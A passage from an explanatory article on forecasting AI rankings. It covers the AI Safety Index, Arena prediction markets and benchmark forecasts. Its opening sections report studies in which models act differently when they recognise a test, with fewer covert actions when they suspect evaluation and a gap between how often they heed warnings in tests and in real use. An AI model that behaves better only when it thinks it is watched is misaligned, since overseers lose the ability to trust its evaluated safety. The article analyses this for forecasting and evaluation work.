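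OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed that awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions. Hobbhahn said that removing signs of awareness increased covert behaviour and adding them decreased it. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore be absent in ordinary use.

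A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models responded to safety warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to Infobae, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

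The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Their success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack and ignored it.

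An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the right objective raised their success rates and telling them a wrong one lowered those rates. The comparison between test and use is less certain because the real cases were only roughly similar to the test cases.

The two sets of results are compatible if models try to do what they believe a test rewards. The purpose of a deception test may be easy to guess, so a model that knows it is being tested scores better, but this knowledge can lower the score on a test whose purpose is easy to mistake. A forecaster can't correct for test awareness by applying the same reduction to every safety score.

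### Stable rankings that reveal less about real use

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate mixes two kinds of behaviour. With a for the share of cases in which it thinks it is being tested,

failure rate = a × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

In an invented example, model A fails 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Model B fails 6 and 8 per cent of the time in the same situations. Between rounds, both models become more aware of tests, but their failure rates in each situation stay the same.

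| Setting | A's awareness | B's awareness | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 50% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Round 2 | 95% | 70% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Real use | 5% | 5% | 19.1% | 7.9% |

Model A ranks as safer in both rounds, and its lead more than doubles. By the usual calculation, a wider gap makes the order more predictable, and the persistence forecast is correct. But model A fails more than twice as often as model B in real use, so someone choosing between them would do better without the test.

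GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models may also behave similarly in use, but it is hard to rule out that the newer one behaves worse and that its greater awareness kept its test scores level.

The study of warnings indicates how far awareness of being tested could distort a ranking. The difference between test and real use was 27 points larger for the most affected model than for the least affected, so two models that behaved equally well in real use could be 27 points apart in the test. Models more than 27 points apart in real use would keep their order.

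According to Infobae, OpenAI still considers fixed sets of test tasks useful for comparing models and detecting regressions, but acknowledges that models may reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and has auditing agents search for failures.

In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review, by outside researchers working inside OpenAI, of how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Checking a ranking across developers would require several companies to release comparable records of real use, so that someone could calculate tau between the test order and the order in practice.

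## How forecasters predict a ranking and check the forecast

Forecasters can predict a ranking by giving each company or model a probability of finishing in each place. They can do this in seven steps:

1. Decide exactly which published result will settle the forecast.
2. Start from the persistence forecast, which is that the last round's order will hold.
3. Use the gaps between scores to estimate how likely each pair is to reverse.
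4. Raise those probabilities if the publisher has announced changes to the test.
5. Add any new models or companies that are likely to appear.
6. Simulate the next round thousands of times.
7. Count how often each competitor finishes in each place.

### Deciding what will count as the result

One evaluation can produce more than one ranking, so forecasters have to specify whether they are predicting letter grades or scores. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, although their overall scores were 2.28 and 2.01. Five of the 36 pairs of companies tie on letter grades, and none tie on scores.

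Artificial Analysis publishes its Safety Index in a launch article, which keeps the results of 1 December 2026, and on a separate leaderboard, which changes as new models are added. Forecasters therefore need to specify which page they are predicting and for what date.

The publisher may also stop rating what was forecast. A survey of predictions for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. Epoch AI explains in a review of the survey that the question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

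Forecasters can check a predicted ranking for the AI Safety Index against the overall scores in the institute's own report. They can leave out any pair with a missing company and cancel the forecast if no new edition appears by a stated date.

### A forecast for the next AI Safety Index

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed Summer 2026 as the current edition, so nobody can score a forecast for the next edition yet. That edition may come out soon, since *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous winter edition came out on 2 December 2025.

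Past editions show how much the gaps between companies usually change. Anthropic, for example, led OpenAI by 0.54 points in Summer 2025 and by 0.36 in Winter 2025, a change of 0.18. Squaring these changes for all pairs of companies, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a typical change of 0.37 points. The figure for the next interval, from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, was also 0.37. If changes in the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero,

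P(same order) = Φ(gap / 0.37)

The formula for sampling error had an extra √2 to allow for error in both rounds. This formula doesn't need it, because 0.37 already measures the change between rounds, whatever the cause. The table applies this formula to neighbouring companies in the Summer 2026 ranking. Its last column uses 0.62, the typical change between the first two editions.

| Pair, higher company first | Gap | Chance of same order (0.37) | Chance of same order (0.62) |
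|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The institute overhauled its indicators between those first two editions, which may be why the gaps changed so much. So the last column is a reasonable choice if the institute announces another overhaul.

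The changes announced so far are smaller. The Future of Life Institute intends to broaden the current harms domain to cover more harms that are hard to measure. Suppose this moved each company's score in that domain up or down by a typical one letter grade, independently of the others. The domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so each overall score would move by about 0.17 and each gap by about 0.24. Independent sources of change combine as squares:

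new typical change = √(0.37² + 0.24²) = 0.44

A large change to one domain would lower Anthropic's chance of staying ahead of OpenAI only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81, and OpenAI's chance of staying ahead of Google DeepMind from 0.77 to 0.73.

The bigger weakness is that 0.37 comes from only two intervals and treats all companies alike. Gaps among the top three companies typically changed by 0.21 points in the first interval and 0.04 in the second. Combining the two gives 0.15, and using that instead of 0.37 would raise the probabilities for the top two pairs to 0.99 and 0.96.

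Those figures are probably too high. In the preceding interval, OpenAI went from 0.23 points behind Google DeepMind to 0.34 ahead, a change of 0.57. The institute announced that reversal in the headline of its press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Across all three intervals, the typical change among the leaders is 0.26, which gives probabilities of 0.93 and 0.85. Gaps among the lower-ranked companies have changed by more than 0.37, so Meta's lead over Z.ai is less secure than it appears in the table.

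### Simulating the next edition

To finish fourth, Meta has to stay above five companies and below three, so the probabilities for individual pairs do not directly give the probability of that rank. A simulation accounts for all these conditions together. It draws a random change for each company, adds it to the company's Summer 2026 score, and ranks the results. The random changes need a standard deviation of 0.26, which is 0.37 divided by √2, because each gap includes the changes of two companies.

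Over enough simulated editions, the results settle at these values:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic first | 83% |
| OpenAI first | 15% |
| Google DeepMind first | 3% |
| The three leaders in the same order as before | 62% |
| Meta fourth | 76% |
| All nine companies in the same order as before | About 4% |

Multiplying the two pair probabilities for the leaders, 0.85 and 0.77, would give 65 per cent for their order instead of 62 per cent. The product is too high because both pairs include OpenAI. A good result for OpenAI makes it more likely to stay ahead of Google DeepMind but also more likely to pass Anthropic.

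The order will almost certainly change somewhere, but the forecast is for only about 3 of the 36 pairs to reverse, which gives a tau of about 0.83. Tau was lower between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, at 0.64, but the lower-ranked companies were much closer together then.

The simulation can also include companies joining or leaving the ranking. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each came last in their first edition, so a new company would probably start near the bottom and not affect the top ranks. The institute kept DeepSeek for only one more edition, but DeepSeek has since released its V4 model, which could earn it a place again. If DeepSeek were dropped, Mistral could rise from ninth to eighth without overtaking anyone. Mistral has a good chance of staying because the institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

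New releases matter far more on a leaderboard of models. The forecaster can simulate at random whether each developer releases a model before the deadline, with a probability based on how often that developer has released models in the past. Each new model then gets its predecessor's score plus a typical improvement and a random amount that differs for each release.

Treating the companies' changes as independent is another simplification. DeepSeek and Z.ai both gained a lot in Winter 2025, and all three Chinese companies lost points in Summer 2026. A forecaster could add a random change shared by all three, which would make their order among themselves more predictable but their order relative to other companies less predictable.

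### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to check probabilities against what happened. For N pairs, with p for the forecast probability that a pair keeps its order and o for the outcome (1 if it does, 0 if it reverses),

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / N

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving every pair a 50 per cent chance always scores 0.25.

Three pairs in the forecast have probabilities of 0.85, 0.77 and 0.51 of keeping their order. If the first two keep their order and the third reverses, the forecast scores (0.15² + 0.23² + 0.51²)/3, or 0.11. Persistence, which gives every pair a probability of 1, scores 0.33. If all three keep their order, persistence scores a perfect 0 and the forecast again scores 0.11.

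Forecasters can test the method on past editions if they use only what was known beforehand. Each row below uses the previous edition's scores and the typical change in gaps between that edition and the one before it. The last column gives every pair the same probability of keeping its order, equal to the share of pairs that did so in earlier comparisons.

| Edition predicted | Typical change used | Reversals | Gap forecast | Persistence | Same probability for all |
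|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 0.62 | 1 of 21 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.37 | 5 of 28 | 0.089 | 0.179 | 0.151 |

The gap forecast did slightly worse than persistence in Winter 2025 and clearly better in Summer 2026. In Summer 2026 it also predicted 4.5 reversals, close to the actual 5.

However, it hardly helped with the order of the lower five companies, which had been almost level in Winter 2025. On those ten pairs it scored 0.24, barely better than a coin toss. Most of its advantage over persistence came from its low confidence on those pairs, which nobody could have predicted reliably.

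### Why a few editions cannot prove skill

The 28 pairs come from only eight companies, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent pairs would. When xAI's score fell by 0.52 in Summer 2026, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all passed it, causing three of the five reversals. Without xAI, the gap forecast would have scored 0.060 and persistence 0.095, which would have cut the forecast's advantage by more than half.

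Chance could also decide which method looks better in the next comparison, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart and about as likely to swap places as not. If they swap and nothing else changes, the gap forecast will beat persistence by 0.023 to 0.028. If all nine companies keep their order, persistence will beat the gap forecast by 0 to 0.022.

A forecaster should therefore average the scores within each edition and treat the edition as one observation. Across the two past editions, the gap forecast beat persistence by an average of 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.066. If those figures held, the average advantage would reach two standard errors after about ten editions, which would take five years because the index comes out about twice a year. Two editions are too few to estimate the variation well, so the number of editions needed could easily be several times larger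 or smaller.

### Markets on the top Arena model

Prediction markets have produced a longer record for Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes and not by safety. A contract pays one dollar if a stated result occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 85 cents implies a probability of about 85 per cent. The two main venues, Polymarket and Kalshi, both run monthly contracts on which model will rank first, but they ask different questions. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December:

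| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which company has the top model? | Which named model is top? |
| Time of check on 31 December | Noon, US Eastern time | 10 a.m., US Eastern time |
| First measure | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Unrounded score, alphabetical order of companies | Score, number of votes, earlier release |

A forecaster can predict the right company but the wrong model. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, followed by two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. If Neon had passed Carbon, a bet on Google would still have won on Polymarket, but a bet on Carbon would have lost on Kalshi. Kalshi also doesn't list every model that could win, and in July, September and October 2026, every model it listed lost.

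Both venues turn off style control, Arena's adjustment for features such as length and formatting that can attract votes regardless of content. Robinhood's *Top AI this week*, a page for a weekly contract in May 2026, includes a reminder for traders to select this setting. Polymarket has also offered the same question with style control on, in a December 2025 contract described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December*. The two settings can rank different models first, so a trader who checks the wrong one might misidentify the leader.

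Tie-break rules have also changed. If Kalshi's "Rank (UB)", or upper-bound rank, follows the interval rule that Arena has used, several models can share first place when their margins of error overlap. Under the older terms in Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every contract lost if models tied for first on this rank. Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon would have produced such a tie if each score had a 6-point margin of error.

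Kalshi's current terms settle such ties by score. Under the interval rule, the model with the highest score always has rank 1, because no other model's whole interval can lie above its own. The tie-break then picks that model, so the rank column can no longer change the winner, although it could under the older terms.

Polymarket made a similar change to its written rules. Its contract for January 2026, as shown on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, used the highest score and settled ties by alphabetical order, so "Google" would have beaten "xAI" in a tie. Its contract for the end of 2026, also on Struct, uses rank first and then unrounded scores, so alphabetical order is very unlikely to decide the result.

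### How far ahead the leader can be predicted

Forecasters can use the monthly winners listed by DeFi Rate, a site that also promotes sign-up offers for prediction markets, to test how often one month's winner also wins one or more months later. Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October.

| Months ahead | Times the same company led | Share |
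|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 of 9 | 22% |

The leading company changed only twice in the record, so these percentages are imprecise, especially the last. Individual models kept the lead less often than companies did. Across the ten pairs of consecutive months for which Kalshi named a winning model, the same company led in nine pairs and the same model in seven.

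A list of winners is enough to check how well persistence did, but measuring the markets' accuracy requires their prices before each result. On 24 November, Polymarket gave Google a 97.25 per cent chance of leading at the end of the month. Google already held the top three places with six days to go, so traders needed little foresight to set this price. In mid-June 2026, a price on Struct implied a 90 per cent chance that Anthropic would lead at the end of that month, which it did. One correct forecast is very little evidence of whether such prices are accurate.

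A proper test would record the price 30, 14, 7 and 1 days before each result and calculate a separate Brier score for each horizon. The one-month baseline gives last month's winner an 86 per cent chance every time. It would have scored 0.12 on whether that company won again, although a forecaster would not have known the 86 per cent figure in advance. Prices may be less informative at longer horizons because fewer people trade. Struct showed only 89 traders and about $10,000 in volume for the end-of-2026 contract.

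### Forecasting a score instead of an order

The survey reviewed by Epoch AI asked its 421 participants to predict levels, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025, but not which model would achieve it. Most participants were early in their careers and expected rapid progress in AI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when forecast, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
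| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Assuming no change predicts scores poorly when every model is improving, but that improvement can leave their ranking unchanged.

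The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI attributes it partly to forecasters who did not extend the existing trend, and partly to those who thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Selective reporting could matter even more for a ranking, because if one developer withholds a score and another publishes, the order can change even if their models' abilities have not.

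The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that these faults had kept scores near 80 per cent. OpenAI's later audit implies a higher error rate. If that rate is right, the highest score a model could reach without having memorised the answers would be below the median forecast.

Checking a forecast of a ranking also takes more complete data than checking a forecast of a score. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. Testing them could not have lowered the best score of 1.13, so the forecast of 1.1 would probably still have looked reasonable. But a forecast that Gemini 3 Pro would rank first could have been wrong without anyone knowing.

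In the survey questions closest to safety, participants forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and the ratings covered a single company. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast of 30 per cent mainly to participants underestimating how much models could help people without expert training.
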